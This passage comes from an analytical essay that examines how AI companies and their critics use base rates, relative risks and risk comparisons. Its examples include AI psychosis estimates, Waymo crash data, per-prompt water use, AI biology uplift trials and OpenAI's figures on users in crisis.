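To check whether readers could survey their 100 closest friends in their heads, Alexander asked them two questions with known answers. He asked how many people close to them had an identical twin and how many were named Michael. The survey gave 0.3% for twins, compared with a true figure of about 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, compared with 1.3% in the United States. These estimates assumed that each reader was thinking of 150 people. If readers had been thinking of only 75, both estimates should have been about half the true figure, so the results are decent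 evidence for the assumption.

It's weaker evidence that readers can spot psychosis. You generally know whether your friend's name is Michael, but a friend can hide a delusion, and Alexander accepts that his estimate covers only cases severe enough for friends to notice. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and apply a fashionable label to someone who is merely odd. He was able to classify 66 of the descriptions that readers gave:

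| What the reader described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| No previous psychosis, but major risk factors | 19 |
| No known risk factors, and became eccentric but not clearly psychotic | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and became fully psychotic | 6 |
| Not really psychosis, such as treating an AI as a romantic partner | 6 |

Alexander set aside the six in the last row and noted that only a tenth of the remaining 60, or six people, had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic. This gave him a strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about a third of that to twice that by chance alone. The strict definition also leaves out anyone whose existing illness a chatbot made worse, so it would be a mistake to quote 1 in 100,000 as the rate of harm.

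Alexander lists other weaknesses. His readers are richer, better educated and keener on AI than most people, though he thinks these differences roughly cancel out and that their friends are more typical. Two readers could have reported the same person, but he thinks this is unlikely because his readers live all over the world. He doesn't adjust for those of the 623,400 people who didn't use chatbots. If only half used chatbots, his loose estimate would be about 1 in 4,000 users.

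The survey's most important gap for judging whether chatbots cause psychosis is its lack of a comparison group. It asked about AI psychosis, and readers decided for themselves which cases to attribute to AI. Some of the 19 people who already had a psychotic illness would presumably have relapsed that year anyway, and a chatbot may have triggered relapses in others, but the survey couldn't distinguish between them. Doctors' records have the same gap. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) found AI psychosis in 28 of 215,712 mental health patients. They counted patients over more than three years and also had no group of non-users, so the rate of close to 1 in 8,000 is less reassuring than it looks.

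Alexander called his result an order-of-magnitude estimate, made in the absence of any other attempt, and it's a good one. He published most of the data and invited readers to look for mistakes. The estimate is useful for ruling out extreme claims, such as that chatbots make one user in a hundred psychotic each year. But neither a company nor its critics can get a relative risk from it.

### The campaign to ignore any risk below double

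The closest parallel to this argument in the tobacco industry's history is its campaign to have relative risks below 2 disregarded. In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classed second-hand smoke as a known cause of lung cancer. It estimated that a woman who lived with a smoker was 1.19 times as likely to get the disease as a woman who lived with a non-smoker. Cities and government departments were using the EPA's report to justify smoking bans.

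Philip Morris responded by trying to change the standard of proof. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) summarises what Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz found in the company's files. In the United States, Philip Morris helped set up The Advancement for Sound Science Coalition, which was meant to look like a grassroots group of scientists and policymakers. In Europe, it promoted a code called "Good Epidemiology Practices", which it had adapted from a proposal by the Chemical Manufacturers Association. Seminars on the code took place in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. They appeared independent, but Philip Morris was connected to all of them.

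Much of the code's appeal came from its name, since it is hard to object to good epidemiology. But according to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Philip Morris's version would have required European policymakers to treat anything below that threshold as too weak to justify action. Legg and colleagues note that the relative risks for second-hand smoke are about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease. One of the campaign's main targets was a large European study of lung cancer by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which eventually reported that risk was 16% higher among non-smokers married to smokers and 17% higher among those exposed at work.

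Unlike an ordinary demand for more evidence, this rule could not have been met by more research, because larger and better studies would only have established more precisely that the relative risk was about 1.2. A British American Tobacco document from 1995 discussed rules for assessing evidence that would "remove the possibility" of smoking restrictions based on claims about risk. According to Bero's chapter, the industry was by then well aware that second-hand smoke was harmful. The attempt to write the threshold into European regulation failed.

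In July 1994, Philip Morris (1994) presented a milder version of the argument in a newspaper advertisement that reprinted an article by Jacob Sullum, the managing editor of *Reason* magazine. *Passive Reporting on Passive Smoke* (Sullum, 1994) quoted the epidemiologist James Enstrom, who called a ratio of 1.19 "minute" compared with the tenfold risk from smoking. Sullum added that with ratios this small, it was difficult to rule out other explanations, such as diet and pollution.

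The article fairly criticized the EPA for using a looser test of statistical significance than usual, accepting a 10% probability of a chance result instead of 5%. It was also right to criticize newspapers for reporting that smoking at home harmed children, based on a survey that didn't control for poverty. Sullum's complaint that only six of the 30 studies had found a statistically significant link was less convincing, because chance should have produced about one such result if second-hand smoke had no effect and the studies were unbiased.

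The worry about small ratios is justified, and it applies to chatbots. Schachtman's *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)*, a lawyer's account of how courts treat such evidence, explains that bias and confounding are more of a concern when a relative risk is small. Confounding happens when something else affects both who uses a product and who falls ill. Suppose, with invented figures, that loneliness doubles the risk of an illness, and that 60% of a chatbot's users are lonely but only a third of non-users are. Users will then fall ill 1.2 times as often as non-users even if the chatbot does nothing. But loneliness that only doubles the risk could never make users ten times as likely to fall ill, which is why this kind of confounding can't plausibly explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

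If you discard every relative risk below 2, you reject results without testing other explanations or considering other evidence. If you suspect that loneliness explains a relative risk of 1.2, you can measure loneliness and compare lonely users with lonely non-users. You can also consider what is already known. Scientists knew that tobacco smoke causes cancer in smokers, which made it much more believable that the smaller dose breathed by people around them also causes cancer, though less often.

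### Why courts use the number two

Philip Morris's number has a basis in civil law, where the person suing usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused their illness. If all we know about someone is that they used the product and fell ill, the probability that the product caused the illness is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. A relative risk of 2 gives exactly 50%, so anything higher means that the product probably caused it. *The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome* (2012) notes that some authorities have proposed this as a standard of proof. Schachtman's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists American cases about this standard, including one from 2001 in which a judge excluded testimony against Baxter Healthcare and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk above 2.

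Even in court, two is only a rough guide. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean ruling about smokers with lung cancer, argues that the formula gives a lower bound on the probability of causation. One reason is that a product can harm some people and protect others. Suppose 300 users would fall ill without a chatbot, and the chatbot causes 100 cases and prevents 40. Then 360 users fall ill, and the formula attributes 60 cases to the chatbot when it actually caused 100. The comment also says that courts have to weigh the formula alongside everything else they know about the person. In a chatbot case, that may include every word of the conversations, while a smoker's tumour comes with no such record.

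A public health agency has a different question to answer. It doesn't need to know which patients a product harmed, only whether it can prevent enough harm to justify the cost. That depends on the number of extra cases, which in turn depends on how many people use the product and how common the illness is. Two invented products show what happens if the agency uses the court's threshold anyway:

| | Product A | Product B |
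|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Base rate | 1 per million a year | 30 per 100,000 a year |
| Relative risk | 5 | 1.2 |
| Extra cases a year | 4 | 60,000 |

An agency that ignored relative risks below 2 would act on product A but not product B. Philip Morris wanted roughly this treatment for second-hand smoke, which slightly raised the risk of common diseases for very many people.

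Masley, Altman and OpenAI's October post don't propose such a threshold, so it would be unfair to compare their use of base rates to the "Good Epidemiology" campaign. They ask how many cases to expect, which is the right place to start. The comparison would be fair if an AI company told regulators to disregard any harm unless its product at least doubled the rate, especially if its own staff believed the product caused a smaller increase.

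### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether a chatbot raises the risk of something, researchers have to compare like with like:

- They need the same outcome in both groups. Nobody who has never used a chatbot can believe that their chatbot is God, so researchers should compare all new psychotic episodes. People once thought that their televisions were sending them secret messages, and if some of the same people now think this about ChatGPT, delusions about AI will become more common even if psychosis doesn't.
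- They need the same period. Masley counted people who are prone to delusions at any time, while Alexander estimated new cases in a year, so one number can't serve as the base rate for the other.
- They need the same kinds of people. Age, country, loneliness and previous illness can all affect both who uses chatbots and who falls ill. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed people to see whether those at higher risk of psychosis use AI more often. A survey at a single moment can reveal such a difference, but it can't easily show which came first.
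- They need a comparison group of similar people who don't use chatbots. This is getting harder to find, because people who still avoid chatbots may be unusual in other ways.

If there aren't enough suitable non-users, researchers could compare heavy users with light ones, though people may use a chatbot heavily because they are already becoming ill. A better option is for a company to release a new model to a randomly chosen half of its users first and compare the two halves. This would show whether one version is more harmful than another, which the company can act on, but not whether chatbots in general are harmful.

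Nobody outside the companies can run that experiment, and nobody has all the records needed for the others. OpenAI knows who uses ChatGPT and what they talk about. It has published estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week, so it can clearly search conversations for such signs. But it usually doesn't find out which users went to hospital or died. Hospitals and coroners know that, but rarely know how much someone used a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues relied on what clinicians happened to write in patients' notes, and they call for studies that include chat logs.

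Someone would have to link the two sets of records confidentially, as medical researchers already do with patients' records. Altman told Carlson that, as far as he knew, OpenAI shares users' information only under subpoena. He also wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects conversations with a doctor. This would be good for users in many ways, although a badly written law could keep the logs from people investigating a death. Until an AI company lets researchers link the records, it can truthfully say that some of its users would have fallen ill anyway, but neither the company nor its critics can say how many.

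## Comparing AI with people, older tools and everyday risks

A defender who cites a base rate is asking whether a product caused any extra harm. Other defenders accept that the product does some harm but compare it with something worse or more familiar. They say, for example, that human drivers crash more often than driverless cars, or that people make things up too, as chatbots do. These comparisons can be useful, because anyone choosing between two options needs to know the risks of both. But they can also make a harm seem unimportant by comparing it with something nobody was thinking of choosing, which is close to tactic 18, normalizing negative outcomes.

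### A chemical industry guide to risk comparisons

In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose proposal Philip Morris later adapted for its epidemiology code, published a manual to help plant managers talk to their neighbours about pollution. The manual, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988), sorted the comparisons a manager might make into five ranks. Sandman later recalled that the association had mainly wanted the appendices, which included tables of risks to compare, and that he, Covello and Slovic wrote the rest to soften them.

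The chapter on comparisons, *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, gives these examples among others:

| Rank | What the manager compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at another time, with an official standard, or with someone else's estimate | The risk is 40% lower than before the plant installed scrubbers |
| 2 | Acting with not acting, two solutions to one problem, or the same risk in two places | Burning the waste or burying it |
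| 3 | An average day with the worst day, or one cause of a disease with all its causes | The emissions would raise a town's lung cancers from 500 a year to 500.15 |
| 4 | A risk with its costs or benefits, or with another specific cause of the same disease | The emissions cause far less lung cancer than natural radon |
| 5 (rarely acceptable) | Unrelated risks | The emissions are less dangerous than driving to the public meeting |

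The ranks reflect how readily a suspicious audience will accept a comparison as relevant, which isn't quite the same as whether the comparison is sound. The three authors relied on experience. Sandman has since said that later research didn't support all of their "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", though he thinks the advice about the worst comparisons has held up.

That advice is easiest to understand from the driving example. A manager who tells neighbours that they took a bigger risk driving to the meeting seems to be claiming that a smaller risk must be more acceptable, and that people who drive have given up their right to object to the plant. Neither claim follows, because people choose to drive, know roughly how dangerous it is and have some control over the danger, while the plant exposes them to its emissions whether they like it or not. The neighbours will also drive just as much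 whatever the plant does, so the risk of driving can't help anyone decide whether the plant should fit a better filter.

Comparing two ways of disposing of the same waste helps managers decide, because the plant has to pick one. But the manual warns them not to leave out any option safer than the one they favour. Burning waste might look excellent beside a leaking landfill, but much less so beside a process that produces half as much waste.

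For AI, then, it's worth asking whether anyone could actually choose the other thing, and whether the speaker has left out something better.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

The best evidence for comparing AI with people concerns Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat and sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo has continued the comparison on its website, covering 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The first two rows below give approximate counts calculated from Waymo's percentages.

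| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | −82% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It takes its figures for human drivers from police records in the same cities, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes in the US go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries to compensate. Without this adjustment, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for serious injuries.

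In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a defender of Waymo concedes that it would be more reassuring if someone else had done this work, but points out that the data were available and "no one else has picked up the baton". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, has since done its own analysis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 977 incidents that driverless car companies had reported to the federal government. They discarded those that weren't real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in only 22% of the remaining 736 if the car had not been covered in expensive sensors.

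The crashes counted included 64 involving driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

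According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo says its taxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". This fairly describes Waymo's figure for serious injuries. In the IIHS study, the taxis were about three times safer when counting all crashes serious enough to report to the police.

Nobody can yet say whether Waymos kill fewer people than human drivers do. The cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles when Zipper (2026) interviewed sceptical researchers for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, though they weren't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that this rate is higher than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. But at the average rate, human drivers would have about 1.6 deaths over the same distance, and would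 have two or more nearly half the time by chance alone. Raifman and Waymo's own director of safety research agree that Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a clear conclusion. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks it will take around 2 billion miles.

Some other objections are partly right. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan complains that Waymos have mostly driven on slow city streets. Leaving freeways out of the human figures partly corrects for this, but Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit, so they couldn't correct for the rest. Koopman points out that Waymos often drive with nobody inside. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars that crashed were empty, so they had no passengers to injure. This lowers the injury figures, but it can't explain why the cars had fewer crashes of all kinds.

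Critics also question comparing self-driving cars with the average human driver, since that average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues defend the comparison because it reflects how people actually drive, but say that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Someone choosing between a Waymo and a taxi would want a comparison with taxi drivers in particular. Open Plans' *NEW STUDY* quotes the traffic expert Sam Schwartz saying that New York's taxi and Uber drivers may be safer per mile than Waymo. However, Gothamist's story on the report now carries a notice that the report's researchers cite discrepancies in the city's data, so this comparison is unsettled.

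Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) presents public transport as a safer alternative to both Waymo and human drivers. It cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. Leaving transit out of the comparison is the sort of omission the chemical manual warned about. A city deciding what to fund should consider transit, though it is a less useful alternative for someone travelling late at night where no buses run.

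Zipper also worries that cheap, pleasant robotaxis will lead people to travel more by car. On the IIHS figures, robotaxis would have more crashes in total than the human drivers they replaced only if they drove more than three times as many miles. But if they mostly took passengers from buses and trains, they could increase crashes at a much lower mileage.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers is a strong argument against taking its cars off the road, but it doesn't answer someone who wants a particular fault fixed. In December 2025, for example, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. That fault needed fixing even though people cause more crashes elsewhere.

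The comparison also covers only one company. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which has since closed, and 10 for Zoox, but these companies didn't publish the mileage needed to turn the counts into rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often the cars crash. IIHS wants the government to make every company disclose its mileage, and Axios reports that Waymo supports IIHS's call for better reporting. Waymo therefore does well on the question about releasing data, but a rival wouldn't if it cited Waymo's record while withholding its own mileage.

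### "People make things up too"

When a chatbot states something false, a defender may reply that people make things up too. That is true, but the comparison is useful only if the defender specifies which people and what they were doing.

A chatbot can make fewer mistakes than a person and still leave more in the finished work if only the person's work is checked. Suppose, as an invented example, that a law firm needs 1,000 summaries of old cases, and that a chatbot would get 20 wrong and a trainee 30. A senior lawyer checks the trainee's work and catches two-thirds of the mistakes, but nobody checks the chatbot's. The firm ends up with 10 mistakes if it uses the trainee and 20 if it uses the chatbot. The best option, which the original comparison left out, is to have the senior lawyer check the chatbot's work too. If the lawyer caught the same share of mistakes, only about 7 would remain.

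Just saying that people make mistakes too provides none of this information. It also doesn't help someone a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime. Newspapers sometimes print false accusations too, but we expect them to publish a correction and try not to do it again.

### The footprint of one prompt

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) estimates that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini apps in May 2025 consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops, and produced greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide, 44 times less than a year earlier. The fall in emissions is a first-rank comparison because it compares the same impact at two dates.

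These figures look small beside household use of water and electricity. One flush of a six-litre toilet uses as much water as about 23,000 such prompts, more than six years' worth at ten a day. Kettles and ovens also use far more electricity than a single text prompt. If you feel guilty about asking Gemini a question, the comparison is a good reason to stop worrying and look for savings elsewhere.

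Most public arguments about AI's use of energy and water, though, are about the total, which can be large even if each prompt uses little. If emissions per prompt fall by a factor of 44 but people send 44 times as many prompts, total emissions stay the same. A town deciding whether to allow a data centre needs to know how much water the building will take from the local supply in a dry summer, which a comparison with a toilet doesn't show.

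You also can't get the total by multiplying Google's figure by the number of prompts, because the figure is a median. Suppose nine prompts use 0.26 millilitres of water each and a tenth, much longer one uses 26. The median is still 0.26, but the average is about 2.8, nearly eleven times higher. Google's figure also covers answering text prompts but not training the models, and a text prompt from May 2025 is a poor guide to what an AI agent uses when it works on a task for hours. Google adjusts its emissions figure for the clean electricity it buys, so the figure may be lower than the emissions of the power stations that supply its data centres.

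None of this makes the per-prompt figure wrong. It is a helpful answer to a question about one person's habits, but a company that gives it in response to a question about a power grid is deflecting, unless it also gives the total.

### Altman's reply to Musk

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and has his own chatbot, Grok, told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT, citing deaths linked to it. Altman's reply began reasonably well. He wrote that almost a billion people use ChatGPT and some "may be in very fragile mental states". According to Complex, he called these situations tragic, said OpenAI felt a huge responsibility, and acknowledged that it needed to protect vulnerable users while keeping ChatGPT useful to everyone else.

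He then turned to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and wrote that crashes linked to it had apparently killed more than 50 people. TechRadar reports that he also called Autopilot "far from a safe thing for Tesla to have released". NDTV mentions a 2024 report that linked Autopilot to nearly 1,000 crashes and over two dozen deaths, so death counts vary by source and date.

Altman's comparison of ChatGPT with Tesla's Autopilot is fifth-rank. Parents don't choose between letting a teenager talk to ChatGPT and letting Autopilot drive, and Tesla's cars don't affect how dangerous ChatGPT is. The two death counts don't show which product is more dangerous, because neither comes with a rate or an estimate of how many of the people would have died anyway. *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* (Sandman, 1993) includes the question of whether the speaker is trying to make the size of the risk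 clear or to "show up" opponents, and Altman was fairly clearly trying to do the second.

Altman was entitled to ask Musk to apply the same standard to Autopilot. If a number of linked deaths is enough to warn people off a product, Musk should warn people off Autopilot too. But that only shows that Musk may be a hypocrite, and his warning could still be good advice. A comparison between ChatGPT and Grok would have been more useful, since people choose between chatbots, but Altman mentioned Grok only to say that he wouldn't start on it.

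### Marginal risk

When people warn that AI could help with weapons, fraud or hacking, others often object that criminals could already find what they need on the internet. Researchers can test this by measuring marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond that of existing tools. They give one group the new tool and another group only the old ones, set both the same task, and compare the results. They can express the result as a relative risk, with the second group as the baseline.

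Marginal risk is also a political argument. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) proposes that lawmakers focus on it and otherwise rely on the laws that already govern computer systems. Casado is a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, and a later a16z plan, set out in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, also calls for any new AI laws to define marginal risks clearly. This focus makes sense, because restricting chatbots won't prevent a crime that is just as easy to commit with a search engine.

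Casado defines marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy", which is much narrower than what researchers measure. Suppose AI lets a fraudster run 100 scams a day instead of 10. A researcher would count the extra 90 as marginal risk, but Casado's definition might exclude them because fraud is an old class of risk. A lawmaker who accepted his definition could conclude that AI had added no marginal risk even if many more people were losing money to scams.

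Casado also asks for "real, thorough research" on risks before governments depart from existing rules. Yet he calls AI "tremendously safe" partly because, he says, it has given us cars that drive better than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors, and his essay cites no research for either claim. Later evidence supports the claim about cars in Waymo's case, but he still asked for stronger evidence of harm than he offered of benefit.

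It is also hard to decide which tools count as existing ones. If each new model makes some crime 20% easier than the previous model did, a company can truthfully say that each release adds little, but after ten releases the crime is about six times easier. To notice this, researchers have to keep comparing new models with a fixed starting point, such as the internet without chatbots, as well as with the latest rival.

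### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured marginal risk in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Between June and August 2025, the volunteers spent 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

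Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is good evidence that a chatbot could not turn an ordinary novice into a competent virologist in the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The team had expected far more people to succeed, and calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

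Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and people who used AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

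The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders. Even so, the trial's methods are good. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and openly discuss the trial's lack of statistical power.

Companies have since replaced all the models in the trial with more capable ones, which may have removed some of the obstacles. For example, the chatbots in the trial often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a better model might avoid such mistakes. Better models may help less with poor manual skills. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on computer tasks that required no manual skill.

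Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their volunteers didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process, and the trial didn't test what AI could do for a trained biologist. A company can fairly cite the trial as evidence about novices and the models of mid-2025. Someone would have to repeat it with a current model before using it as evidence that the current model is safe.

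### Which comparisons help with a choice

A comparison informs a choice when the person deciding could pick either option, or could decide whether to add the new risk to the old one. Otherwise it changes the subject. The same comparison can do both, depending on what the critic asked:

| Comparison | A question it helps with | A question it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo and the average driver | Should Waymos replace some human drivers? | Should Waymo fix a known fault? |
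| A chatbot and a person doing the same task | Who should do the task, and who should check it? | Should the company correct a false accusation? |
| One prompt and one toilet flush | Should I worry about my own prompts? | Can the town supply a data centre? |
| ChatGPT and Autopilot | Does Musk judge both companies by one standard? | Is ChatGPT safe for a vulnerable relative? |
| AI and the internet | Does AI make a weapon easier to build? | Is it already too easy? |

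## Calling the reported cases rare

When nobody disputes that a chatbot harmed someone, the company can still reply that this hardly ever happens. A company that uses this rare-case framing may be making any of three claims:

- Few people come to harm.
- Few of the chatbot's answers are bad.
- The bad answers came from unusual prompts.

Harmful answers can be rare in one sense and not in another. A chatbot that gives one terrible answer in a million will still give thousands a day if people send it billions of messages a day. And a prompt that is unusual among all users may be common among people in a crisis.

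### OpenAI's figures for users in distress

In its October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. It called conversations that raise safety concerns, such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, "extremely rare". OpenAI gave only percentages. The numbers of people below apply those percentages to the 800 million weekly users that Altman said ChatGPT had shortly before the post.

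| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people are in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

Journalists quickly converted the percentages into numbers of users, as in The Daily Aus' headline *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) reported critics' objection that "extremely rare" still meant hundreds of thousands of people. It also described the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI had counted separately.

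"0.15% of users" and "1.2 million people" are the same estimate, but the percentage sounds negligible and the count sounds like an emergency, so it's best to give both. OpenAI usually uses counts when it describes benefits. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) begins by saying that more than 900 million people a week use ChatGPT "to improve their daily lives", a figure that includes all users, whether or not their lives improve. A company that reports its benefits as a count and its harms as a percentage is applying different standards to them.

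The choice of a week also affects the figure. Over a year, the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to about 62 million, or nearly 8% of users, if they were different people every week. OpenAI's post doesn't help to narrow that range.

### What to divide by

A rate depends on its denominator, the total you divide the cases by. A hypothetical chatbot has 1 million weekly users, who send it 50 million messages. A thousand of the users are in a crisis, and the chatbot gives 100 of them one dangerous answer each.

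| Denominator | Rate of dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| All messages | 1 in 500,000 |
| All users | 1 in 10,000 |
| Users in a crisis | 1 in 10 |

All three rates are accurate. But if another million people joined and asked only for recipes, the rate per user would halve without anyone being safer. The rate among users in a crisis wouldn't change, and it matters most for safety because it measures how likely the chatbot is to fail someone who badly needs a good answer.

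OpenAI's percentages are lower for messages than for users, partly because someone who mentions suicide once in a week may also send fifty messages about work. The percentage of messages showing signs of suicidal thoughts was only a third as high as the percentage of users, even though OpenAI used a broader definition for messages, counting implicit signs as well as explicit ones.

The percentages in OpenAI's table of signs correspond to the thousand people in a crisis in the example, not to the 100 who got dangerous answers, so none of them is a rate of harm. The base rate suggests that many of the 1.2 million would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. The figures therefore don't support critics who cite the 1.2 million as people whom ChatGPT harmed, or OpenAI if it cites the 0.15% as evidence that ChatGPT harms few people.

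The number of failures depends on how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress. OpenAI said that its latest update had cut the rate of responses that didn't fully meet its standards by an estimated 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it didn't say what the rate had been. It could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million users got one response in such a conversation each week, a 3.5% rate would mean 42,000 inadequate responses a week, and a 0.35% rate would mean 4,200.

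To calculate the reduction, OpenAI must have estimated the rates before and after the update, so it could have published them with suitable warnings. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, as saying that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them, and OpenAI's report of a large improvement without the starting rate is a good example.

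### Why 91% doesn't mean 108,000 failures

OpenAI did publish some absolute scores, but they came from tests. Its automated graders rated the updated model's responses acceptable in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm and 92% of those about other mental health problems. The 9% failure rate in the suicide and self-harm tests doesn't show that ChatGPT fails 9% of its suicidal users, which would be 108,000 people a week.

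The 9% failure rate in OpenAI's tests shouldn't be applied to all conversations. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI explained that it deliberately built the tests around difficult cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The real failure rate is therefore likely to be below 9%, but we can't tell from the tests how far below.

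Choosing hard cases can also exaggerate an improvement. If you collect questions that one model answered badly, that model will score low on them, and a different model will probably score higher even if it is no better overall. This may explain part of the rise from 27% to 92% on the mental health test.

OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare responses to challenging conversations. They found 39% fewer undesirable responses about psychosis and similar problems from the updated model than from an older one, GPT-4o, and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm. This is better evidence that something improved, although the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The automated score implies a much larger reduction, about 89%, but the baseline was an earlier version of GPT-5, so the two results don't contradict each other.

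### False positives

OpenAI correctly warned that because these conversations are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers. A program that searches for signs of a crisis will miss some real cases and wrongly flag some people who are fine. When real cases are rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber them.

Suppose 500 of a million users show signs of psychosis, and the program finds 400 of them. The table shows how the results change as the program becomes slightly more likely to flag a user without those signs.

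| Other users wrongly flagged | Real cases found | False alarms | Reported rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 400 | 100 | 0.05% | 80% |
| 0.05% | 400 | 500 | 0.09% | 44% |
| 0.10% | 400 | 1,000 | 0.14% | 29% |

The true rate is 0.05% in every row. Even in the last row, where the program correctly classifies 99.9% of the people without signs of psychosis, the reported rate is nearly three times the true rate.

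The program's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of real cases it finds. OpenAI explained in a footnote that there is a trade-off between the two. A program that flags only the most obvious cases raises few false alarms but misses many people, so OpenAI accepted some false alarms to find more of the real cases.

The 560,000 could therefore be too high. It could also be too low, since the program will have missed some people and others don't tell ChatGPT about their symptoms. OpenAI's post doesn't give the program's precision or recall, so nobody outside the company can correct the estimate. OpenAI wrote "possible signs", so a journalist who reports 560,000 psychotic users is misstating the company's claim.

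False positives are a good reason to doubt a program's count of affected users, but not to doubt a case in which a family has a transcript of a chatbot encouraging a delusion.

### Anthropic's study of Claude

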